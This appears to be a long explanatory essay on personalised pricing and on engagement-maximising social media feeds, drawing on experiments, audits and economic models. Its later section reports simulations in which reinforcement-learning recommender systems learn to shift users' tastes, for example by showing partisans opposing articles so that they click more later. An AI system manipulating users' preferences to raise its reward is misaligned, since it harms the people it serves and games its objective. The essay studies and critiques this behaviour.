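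A price difference alone does not show that a company used personal data, as James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. Researchers can rule out changing demand by having many people look up the same product at the same moment. If the prices still differ, researchers can check whether they vary with people's age, income or shopping history. If they do not, the shop may be running a random test or using data that the researchers lack.

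### From data to a price

A shop can see only whether people bought at the prices it showed them, not the highest price each would have paid (their willingness to pay). It therefore has to estimate how the chance of a purchase falls as the price rises, and how this differs between people.

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job candidates. In late summer 2015, the site quoted 7,867 new customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399 a month. Doubling the usual price of $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only about a quarter.

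The researchers then fitted a model in which the chance that an employer subscribes at price p is

P(p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp)).

Here a reflects how much the employer wants the service, and b, normally a negative number, reflects how strongly a higher price deters it. Both depend on details the employer entered at registration, such as its state, the type of job and whether the job came with medical insurance. Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price for each employer is the one that maximises p × P(p).

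Suppose two employers each have a 40 percent chance of subscribing at $100. At $200, the first has a 15 percent chance and the second has a 30 percent chance. The site expects $40 from the first employer at the lower price and $30 at the higher one, so it should quote $100. It expects $40 and $60 from the second, so it should quote $200. The calculation doesn't depend on why the second employer is less sensitive to price.

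Employers had answered these questions so that ZipRecruiter could recommend suitable candidates. Dubé and Misra think employers had little reason to lie, because false answers would have led to worse candidates. Most also would not have found out that prices differed, since the site did not publish them. So the information customers give to get better recommendations can also be used to charge them more.

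Purchase records are often more informative than demographic data for personalising prices, and supermarkets with loyalty cards have a great many of them. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that Netflix could have raised its profits by only 0.8 percent by tailoring prices to demographic data.

### Four buyers

Whether buyers gain from personalised pricing depends partly on how finely the seller can tell them apart. Suppose a seller has no costs and four possible buyers, who would pay at most £7, £10, £18 and £20.

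| What the seller can do | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge one price | £18 | £36 | £2 |
| Separate two groups | £7 and £18 | £50 | £5 |
| Separate three groups | £7, £10 and £18 | £53 | £2 |
| Charge each person separately | £7, £10, £18 and £20 | £55 | £0 |

With one price, the seller does best at £18. Two people buy, and the one who would have paid £20 gains £2. At £10, three people would buy, but the seller would earn only £30.

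If the seller can separate the buyers into two groups, it charges the two less eager buyers £7 and keeps the price at £18 for the other two. Everyone now buys, and nobody pays more than before. The £10 buyer gains £3 and the £20 buyer still gains £2. But once the seller knows what each person would pay, it can charge exactly that and take the entire surplus.

According to *Personalised Pricing* (2025), charging customers different prices increases welfare only if it significantly increases total sales by reaching people the seller did not serve before. As the seller divides customers into smaller and more similar groups, the benefit generally shifts from customers to the seller.

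The result also depends on which buyers are grouped together. A seller with misleading data might group the £7 buyer with the £20 buyer, and the £10 buyer with the £18 buyer. It would then charge £20 in the first group and £10 in the second. Its profit would be £40 and consumer surplus would be £8, more than in any row of the table, although the £7 buyer would buy nothing.

### Most buyers gain, but buyers lose overall

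The ZipRecruiter experiment is unusually good evidence because it varied real prices and then tested the personalised ones, although the customers were businesses. Dubé and Misra calculated that the most profitable single price was $327 a month. Compared with that price, personalised prices would have raised what the site earned per prospective customer by 19 percent, from $39.01 to $46.57, and reduced consumer surplus by 25 percent, from about $95 to $71. Total surplus, the combined benefit to buyers and seller, would have fallen because the buyers' loss was about three times the site's gain.

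Even so, 63 percent of employers would have paid less than $327. The median price was $277, but prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and a few employers at the top had a large effect on the average. Smaller employers tended to get lower prices. Personalised pricing can be better overall if a dollar of benefit matters more when it goes to someone who gets little from the service, and Dubé and Misra show that this does not require a very strong preference for equality.

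However, ZipRecruiter had never charged $327. Every personalised price was higher than the $99 that employers were paying before the experiment, so the 63 percent gained only in comparison with a hypothetical increase to $327.

In a second experiment, in autumn 2015, the site quoted new customers $99, $249 or a personalised price of no more than $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices, close to what the model had predicted. The researchers estimated an 87 percent probability that personalised pricing was more profitable than charging everyone $249.

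The $499 limit protected buyers a great deal. With the limit, personalised pricing reduced estimated consumer surplus by only 2 percent compared with a single price of $327, and raised profit by 8 percent. Compared with the single price of $249 that the site actually tested, it reduced consumer surplus by 11 percent.

After the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price by $150, to $249 a month. This probably cost employers more than then adding personalised pricing would have, because those who still subscribed all paid the extra $150. A seller that collects data to personalise prices may also discover that it could charge everyone more.

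Restricting the data a seller can use does not reliably help buyers. Dubé and Misra simulated prices based on different combinations of the employers' answers. Every combination left buyers worse off than the best single price, but some that left out answers were worse for buyers than using all of them.

The evidence on ordinary shoppers relies more on simulation. Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano used 2018 records from an American supermarket, covering 20,748 loyalty-card holders and 24 product types. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more*, prices based on a year of purchases would raise profits by 7.1 percent. About 84 percent of shoppers would be better off, but total consumer surplus would fall. For example, if 84 shoppers each saved £1 and 16 each paid £8 more, shoppers would lose £44 overall.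 The supermarket never charged these prices, and the model leaves out competition from other supermarkets.

The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that personalised pricing mostly works as a discount for price-sensitive shoppers, who often have lower incomes. ZipRecruiter's lower prices for smaller employers partly support this. But as Nordqvist notes, people with similar earnings can differ in how urgently they need something and in what alternatives they have. Someone on a low income who lives near only one shop may be less sensitive to its prices than a richer person with a car.

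### When sellers compete

The example with four buyers had only one seller, and competition can reverse its result. In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) analyse a market with several sellers. They find that personalised pricing benefits consumers and harms sellers if most potential customers buy from any of them, because the product is cheap to make or there are many sellers, and does the opposite if few do.

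Suppose a town has two kettle shops, and everyone buys a kettle from one or the other. If a shop has a single price, it can't cut that price to win over its rival's customers without also charging its own loyal customers less, so it may not bother. With personalised prices, it can offer the discount only to its rival's customers. The rival has to respond, and both shops end up competing for each customer. If many people would rather have no kettle than buy from either shop, the shops compete less for the same customers and can use customer data mainly to charge the keenest buyers more.

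Rhodes and Zhou also find that consumers can be worse off when only some sellers have the data than when all or none do. This is a concern on large platforms, where one company may know much more about shoppers than smaller competitors do.

Competition may also weaken if sellers use similar algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves, in a model with two sellers, that the more their algorithms' predictions agree, the more often both choose the same price and the worse off consumers are. Two shops that buy their pricing software from the same company might therefore compete less for each customer than Rhodes and Zhou's result suggests.

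### Taxi fares based on waiting time

*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies a taxi platform on which drivers bid for trips and passengers choose between the offers. A passenger might choose between a taxi that arrives in three minutes and a cheaper one that arrives in ten. Passengers' choices over many trips reveal how much they will pay to avoid waiting, which a platform would need to know to set personalised fares.

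Personalised fares would reduce consumer surplus by 2.5 percent but increase total surplus by 5.2 percent, after allowing for changes in drivers' bids. The platform and the drivers would both gain. Because total surplus would rise, unlike at ZipRecruiter, the platform could in principle compensate passengers and still gain, but nothing would require it to.

Buchholz and colleagues also considered fares that depend on how long the driver would take to arrive but use no data about the passenger. These would give the platform a significant part of the extra profit it would earn from personalised fares, and passengers would be better off too. People in a hurry could choose to pay more for a nearby taxi without the platform having to identify them in advance.

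### What audits have found

In an early large audit of online prices, published in 2014, Aniko Hannak and colleagues searched 16 shopping and travel sites using the accounts and cookies of about 300 people. They also ran identical control searches to measure how much the results varied by chance. Nine of the sites showed some personalisation. Orbitz and CheapTickets gave logged-in members lower prices on some hotels. Expedia and Hotels.com sorted visitors into groups, apparently at random, and showed some groups more expensive hotels first, so price steering can also be part of a random test. The findings are too old to describe these sites today, but they show that outsiders can detect such practices.

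The best-known recent audit examined the grocery platform Instacart. In September 2025, 437 volunteers put the same products from the same shop in their baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. According to *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports, 193 of the submissions were usable, covering three Safeway and two Target stores.

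About 74 percent of the products had more than one price. For these products, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and at most 23 percent. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8 percent of shoppers saw the lowest total.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The estimate assumes that the household regularly gets the higher prices. If Instacart assigns shoppers to price groups at random and changes the groups, a household will sometimes pay more and sometimes less. Even in a single test, the shopper with the cheapest basket overall saw the highest price for peanut butter.

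The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or earlier use of Instacart. Most shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for each product. Both findings fit the company's statement that it assigned customers to tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. They do not rule out personalisation, because 193 people are too few to detect small effects, and Instacart has information about its customers that the researchers lacked.

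It is also unclear who set some of the prices. Instacart told the researchers that retailers control their prices on the platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge to cover its own costs and testing how large the charge should be.

Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, according to *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Associated Press, 2025). Instacart now promises that two families who order the same products from the same store at the same time will see the same prices. But it still offers promotions and discounts, and it told the researchers that brands "may use behavioral data" to decide on them. Two families who see the same prices could therefore still pay different amounts.

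### Uber's separate offers to passengers and drivers

A ride-hailing company can vary both what the passenger pays and what the driver receives. When Uber started in the UK, the fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced a system in London that sets the fare and the driver's pay independently. For example, if a passenger used to pay £20 and the driver got £15 of it, Uber can now charge £23 and offer the driver £13, which doubles its own income from the trip to £10.

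*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024 by 258 British drivers, who had used their data protection rights to get their records from Uber. In the year after the change, passengers paid more and Uber's median share of the fare rose. On some trips, its share reached 50 percent. Most drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting for work, although a few earned more.

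This shows that Uber gained at the expense of both sides, but not that it personalised either price. According to Binns and colleagues, the system considers the place and time of the trip, the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The predicted probability of cancelling could depend on a person's past behaviour, or only on the type of trip. The drivers in the study were volunteers, and because it compares the service before and after the change, other developments in those years may explain part of the difference.

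Concealment makes it harder for either side to respond. Drivers cannot see the passenger's fare, and Uber prohibits them from asking. Since December 2024 it has told them its average share for each week, but not its share for each trip. Asked about press reports of shares as high as 47 percent, Uber said that its share was lower when averaged over a week and had been stable for many years. Both statements could be true even if the share varies greatly from trip to trip. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) found an average share of 30 percent in 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, but the share on any particular ride could have been very different.

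Personalised pay would matter more to drivers than personalised fares usually do to passengers. Someone who takes a taxi twice a month loses a few pounds if the fare is too high, but a driver who accepts low offers may get them all day. According to James, the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether formulas for drivers' pay use information such as how often a driver accepted earlier offers. If they do, drivers who badly need the money could receive lower offers because they rarely refuse.

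### Does a personalised price manipulate the buyer?

A shop that charges one shopper €60 for a kettle and another €52 has not necessarily manipulated the first shopper, who saw the price and could decide whether the kettle was worth it. Whether the shop bypassed that shopper's judgement depends on what it hid, what the shopper expected and why it thought they would pay more.

The shop usually hides the fact that other people see a lower price. Someone who knew about the €52 offer could wait for a voucher or ask for the same deal. But on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, hiding the lower price is manipulation only if the shop also exploits a weakness in how the person decides, and a strong desire for a kettle does not count as one.

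The case for calling a personalised price manipulative is stronger if the shopper assumes that everyone pays the same. They may then take €60 as the going rate and stop looking. A shop that relies on this mistake acts manipulatively on Noggle's theory. Fewer people would be misled in a market where everyone haggles, or by coupons, which most people know vary between customers. Many shoppers also object to individual prices. In a 2025 survey that James describes, 72 percent of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

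A notice that the price is personal would correct the false belief that everyone is offered the same price. However, shoppers still would not know whether they were paying more or less than other people. Groundwork Collaborative identifies this weakness in New York's disclosure law.

The most objectionable prices are based on evidence that a person will not or cannot go elsewhere. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the Federal Trade Commission gives two examples in its proposed policy statement. A taxi app charges more when the customer's phone has no competing apps, and a delivery company charges more when data suggest that the customer cannot easily leave home.

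The taxi passenger could install another app, so the company profits from the passenger's failure to compare prices. If the company also hides what it is doing, its conduct fits most of the definitions of manipulation. The person who cannot leave home, by contrast, may understand the price perfectly and pay it because they have no good alternative. That is closer to exploitation or coercion, and disclosure would do little to help.

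Pricing models do not make this distinction by themselves. In the formula that Dubé and Misra used, b is close to zero for anyone who would accept a higher price, whether they are rich, love the product, cannot leave the house or never check other shops. A seller can therefore charge inattentive people more without deciding to, though by Baron's standard it would be reckless to continue once it knew.

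The clearest sign of manipulation in the Instacart audit was the discount shown on a bottle of ketchup at a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The price was $4.99 for all the shoppers, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. At least some shoppers must have got a false impression of how much they were saving, unless the original price had also varied between them. The researchers could not establish why the original prices differed.

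### How common is personalised pricing?

Nobody outside the companies knows how common personalised pricing is. Dubé and Misra wrote in 2022 that its extent was unknown. Later audits have not changed this, because they cover only a few companies and researchers can see the prices but not the reasons for them. Personal discounts are harder to study, because they may arrive by email or appear only in one customer's app.

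Companies have a financial reason to personalise prices, but customers may object. Instacart stopped its tests within weeks of the audit, even though it says the tests used no personal data. ZipRecruiter's managers limited personalised prices to $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill if they charged more. This caution might mean that personalised pricing is rare, or that companies prefer forms of it that customers are less likely to notice.

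The Federal Trade Commission is concerned that personalised pricing is spreading to markets where prices did not previously depend on personal data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding 'Personalized Pricing'* (2026). The commission's evidence has been indirect, because its January 2025 findings came from companies that supply pricing tools and it published hypothetical examples to protect business secrets.

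On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it had ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each must respond within 45 days of receiving its order, and the commission has not said when it will publish what it learns.

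## Do content feeds give people what they want?

Most social media feeds are free to open, so they take users' attention rather than their money. A bad outcome might be an hour spent watching videos when the user would rather have slept, or a worse opinion of their neighbours. The user cannot get the hour back, and each video is so short that it hardly seems worth refusing. It is also harder to say what would have been better than it is with a purchase, where a €60 kettle can be compared with a €25 one.

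### From predictions to a feed

A feed ranks items much as an online shop does, but it predicts different behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the system behind one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app or keeps swiping, the system scores several million videos based on how long it expects the user to watch each one and whether it expects them to like or share it. It then sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. The company weights each prediction according to its business goals.

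In simplified form, a feed that also predicts replies might use this formula:

score = a × expected seconds watched + b × chance of a like + c × chance of a reply

Suppose the score gives each second of viewing a weight of a = 1, a like b = 20 and a reply c = 40. The system predicts that a user will watch a friend's holiday video for 12 seconds, with a 30 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply, so the video scores 12 + 6 + 0.8 = 18.8. For an insulting political clip, it predicts 15 seconds of viewing, a 5 percent chance of a like and a 20 percent chance of a reply. The clip scores 15 + 1 + 8 = 24 and ranks first, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the company reduced c to 10, the friend's video would rank first, by 18.2 to 18.

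In April 2023, Twitter used predictions of ten kinds of engagement to rank tweets, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). *Bonsai* (2025) reports that most social media platforms rank by predicted engagement, although some have begun to add other signals. Platforms could ask users what they want to see, but few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, while everyone who scrolls produces engagement data.

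Advertising gives companies another reason to maximise the time people spend on their apps. Users of the Chinese app spend about 1.8 hours a day on it and see roughly 400 videos. If one video in 20 were an advertisement, a 10 percent increase in viewing would mean two more advertisements per user per day, or 800 million across all users. The app also earns commissions on products sold through videos and on virtual gifts to live-streamers, which also depend on how much people use it. A feed that satisfied people in ten minutes would earn less per visit, though it might gain if they came back more often.

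### How longer sessions can bring less benefit

Even a company that cared only about its users could serve them badly by maximising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

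Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the app and enjoys the content until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts faster. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item before the considered self has a chance to stop. The model measures benefit by the considered self's preferences and uses four quantities:

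- v is the average value of an item while the considered self is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the considered self has had enough and only impulse keeps the user scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

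average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self does not open the app.

The table shows some invented feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
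| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Much harder to put down | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder to put down, but better | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| Much harder to put down, but better | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 10 |

A company that saw sessions grow from 10 items to about 20 could not tell whether the benefit to users had doubled or almost disappeared. If it then raised p above about 0.91 without improving the content, the considered self would stop opening the app. Engagement would rise steadily and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who suddenly delete their accounts are often heavy users.

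Engagement is a good guide to benefit when impulse plays no part, as in the first two rows. It can also be one when the content that is hardest to put down is the most worthwhile, but only up to a point. In the last two rows, v rises by the same amount as p. Benefit rises until p is about 0.68 and then falls, while sessions keep getting longer.

The model leaves out the company's interest in profit, which can make feeds worse for users. In a simulation from *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026), the feed that maximised engagement was best for the platform but led users to consume more than was good for them. A feed designed for users' benefit limited this overconsumption.

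The considered self may not always be right. Someone who plans to watch lectures may have a better evening watching dogs on skateboards. But if the considered self is a fair guide, a feed that keeps people scrolling by raising p comes close to manipulation on Sunstein's account, because it acts on them before they deliberate. By Baron's standard, much would depend on whether the company had evidence that people regretted the extra time.

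### Do users value what the algorithm picks?

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without having chosen between the two feeds.

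Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, even though participants said they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

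Ranking by stated preferences would not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by that person's ratings, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the reordering removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from political opponents that people would welcome.

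*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that feeds could be more balanced. When participants arranged their own news feeds, the results resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random orderings did. Their choices did not lead to echo chambers, and they said they wanted to see politically diverse views. But people carefully arranging a feed for researchers may choose more serious news than they would enjoy reading after work, so neither their choices nor their clicks are conclusive evidence of what they want.

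### Would people scroll less if they could?

Researchers can also test whether people use an app more than they want to by letting them restrict their own use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how much they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which they usually could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access, which would make little sense if they expected to be able to stop whenever they wanted.

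To test separately for habit, the researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now apparently makes it easier to use them less later. Likewise, using them more now makes it harder to use them less later, an effect that Kleinberg and colleagues' model does not include.

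Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because overuse today also strengthens the habit in the future. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to costs, but most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger effect.

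Individuals vary widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a later account of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. The researchers value the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Paying people to cut back improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they concentrated better. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

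The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had become so dominant, and its volunteers were 34 years old on average. It measured the use of whole apps, including web browsers, which have no feed of their own. In March 2026, a US court held Meta and Google liable for deliberately addictive design, but the experiment does not show how much of the overuse comes from ranking rather than from notifications, friends or boredom.

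### What happens when researchers change the feed?

Experiments that change only the feed can separate its effects from those of the rest of the app. Most have measured political attitudes rather than whether users get what they want, but some have also recorded time spent and satisfaction.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. In related experiments, researchers also found no effect on polarisation when they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. The results weakened the claim that feed algorithms were a main cause of political hostility. However, the participants had used the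 algorithmic feed for years, and switching it off could not reveal its earlier effects on them.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of moving users onto and off the algorithmic feed. In summer 2023, they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged with X. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party identification, polarisation and well-being did not change significantly.

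Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed. The Meta experiments may have missed a similar effect, although the two companies' algorithms may not have favoured the same content.

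The result also makes it harder to treat a chronological feed as a neutral measure of what people want, because an algorithm may have introduced them to many of the accounts they follow. However, only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed at the start. These users had rejected X's default setting, so the algorithm might affect other new users differently.

Other researchers have used browser extensions to change feeds without the platforms' help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). For ten days, they moved such posts down the feeds of some of their 1,256 participants and up the feeds of others, removing none. The reordering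 made people who saw fewer hostile posts feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more feel about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University.

The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months on Facebook, X and Reddit. It assigned 9,386 people to either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or carefully reasoned posts, while others added reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Together, the alternatives reduced the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100.

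The effects on time spent were small and inconsistent. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The experimental ranking seems to have kept these users on X longer than X's own ranking did, so a company could sometimes change its feed without losing attention. The experiment covered only desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones.

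Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, mainly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes. Users' well-being did not change. Some of these feeds replaced political posts that people may have valued. Reducing political hostility may be good for society, but it is a different aim from giving each user what they want, and someone has to choose between the two.

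### Can a feed change what people want?

A system that maximises engagement over a longer period has an incentive to change people's existing preferences, as well as serve them, if some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Engineers at YouTube, Meta and other companies have worked on such systems, which use reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error which sequence of actions produces the most reward.

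In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how a feed can change its users' tastes. The simulation represents both tastes and feed items as directions, and users engage more with items that align more closely with their tastes. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a system could increase engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

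They then compared a short-sighted system, which maximised immediate engagement, with a long-term system that used reinforcement learning. To check whether either system had changed people in a worrying way, they also scored its recommendations against users' original tastes and against the tastes users would have developed after seeing random items.

| System | Engagement by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after random items |
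|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved the highest engagement, but mostly by leading users to want what it showed them. Its recommendations were worthless when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, though less. The last row shows a version that the researchers penalised for recommendations that would have suited users badly if it hadn't influenced their tastes. Its engagement was somewhat lower, but its recommendations stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted.

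These numbers show that such a system can learn to change preferences if doing so is rewarded, but the researchers designed the setting to reward it. The tastes they used for comparison are also only rough standards, because people often come to like things they did not like at first, and nobody develops their interests by looking at random items. Carroll and colleagues say that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

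Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the problem "user tampering". Tampering is possible if the system can gain reward by influencing a user's preferences, and it occurs if the system makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

In one simulation, a system recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five artificial users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user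 was on. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on.

By a rough estimate, this strategy gains more clicks than it loses. Showing eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If they raised the chance of a click on left-wing articles from 40 to 75 percent, the highest the simulation allowed, the next 15 articles would bring in 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks. The system did not use this strategy on the centrist user.

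The strategy works only if articles from the other side polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies that support this, but Stray and colleagues describe a field experiment in which subscribing to news from the other side slightly reduced polarisation. If that response is more typical, the strategy would not work for a real system, though the system might learn another that does.

The evidence that feeds change preferences to make users more predictable still comes mainly from simulations. The experiment on X comes closest to supporting part of this claim, since the algorithm had a lasting effect on whom people followed and what they thought about current events. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether these changes made users easier to predict, or whether that was why the algorithm promoted conservative posts.

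Luo and colleagues provide field evidence that a feed and its users can change each other's behaviour. In spring 2022, a Chinese video app recorded 28 celebrities gently telling viewers to go to bed. For a week, its system gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users, until each user had seen one. Compared with a control group, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

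The researchers conclude that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and learned to show them more when they responded to the reminders. On this interpretation, the campaign revealed existing preferences, and the feed became better at satisfying them. But the evidence for that improvement is that people watched more, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against drawing this inference. Someone who keeps watching celebrity videos after being told to go to sleep may value them or may just find it hard to stop.

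## Are recommendations safer inside a paid subscription?

A music or film service that charges only a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber listens or watches for longer. It also has no equivalent of the €60 kettle, because the subscriber pays the same whichever song or film comes next. Someone who dislikes a song can skip it within seconds. Similarly, Grisse exempts subscriptions because choosing a film creates no new contract.

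The service also wants its customers to stay. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) points out that people faced with a catalogue of over 100 million tracks may listen less and eventually cancel. Good recommendations therefore help both the subscriber and the service. At £12 a month, a subscriber who stays for two more years brings in £288, far more than a service could save by playing one song instead of another.

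This protects subscribers only from recommendations bad enough to make them leave. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) describes experiments in which the online radio service Pandora played songs more or less often depending on who owned the recordings. Total listening time hardly changed. Listeners may not have noticed, or may have liked the substitutes just as much. Either way, Pandora could move plays from one record company to another without losing much of its audience.

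### Same fee, different costs

Pandora had a reason to do this, because a service that charges a flat fee earns the same whichever songs it plays but pays more for some songs than for others. In 2014 Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, agreed to accept lower royalties from Pandora in return for more plays. Netflix also saved money through recommendations when it rented out DVDs. It filtered out films that were out of stock, which sent customers towards discs it already owned and reduced demand for new releases. That may have suited customers too, since they did not have to wait.

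Bourreau and Gaudin's model shows how far a service would go. A single platform charges everyone a flat fee P and carries music from two labels, A and B. Each listener has an ideal mix, in which A's share is x. This share varies evenly across listeners from 0 to 1. The ideal mix is worth v to every listener. If the platform instead gives A a share of ρ, the subscription is worth

v − t(ρ − x)²,

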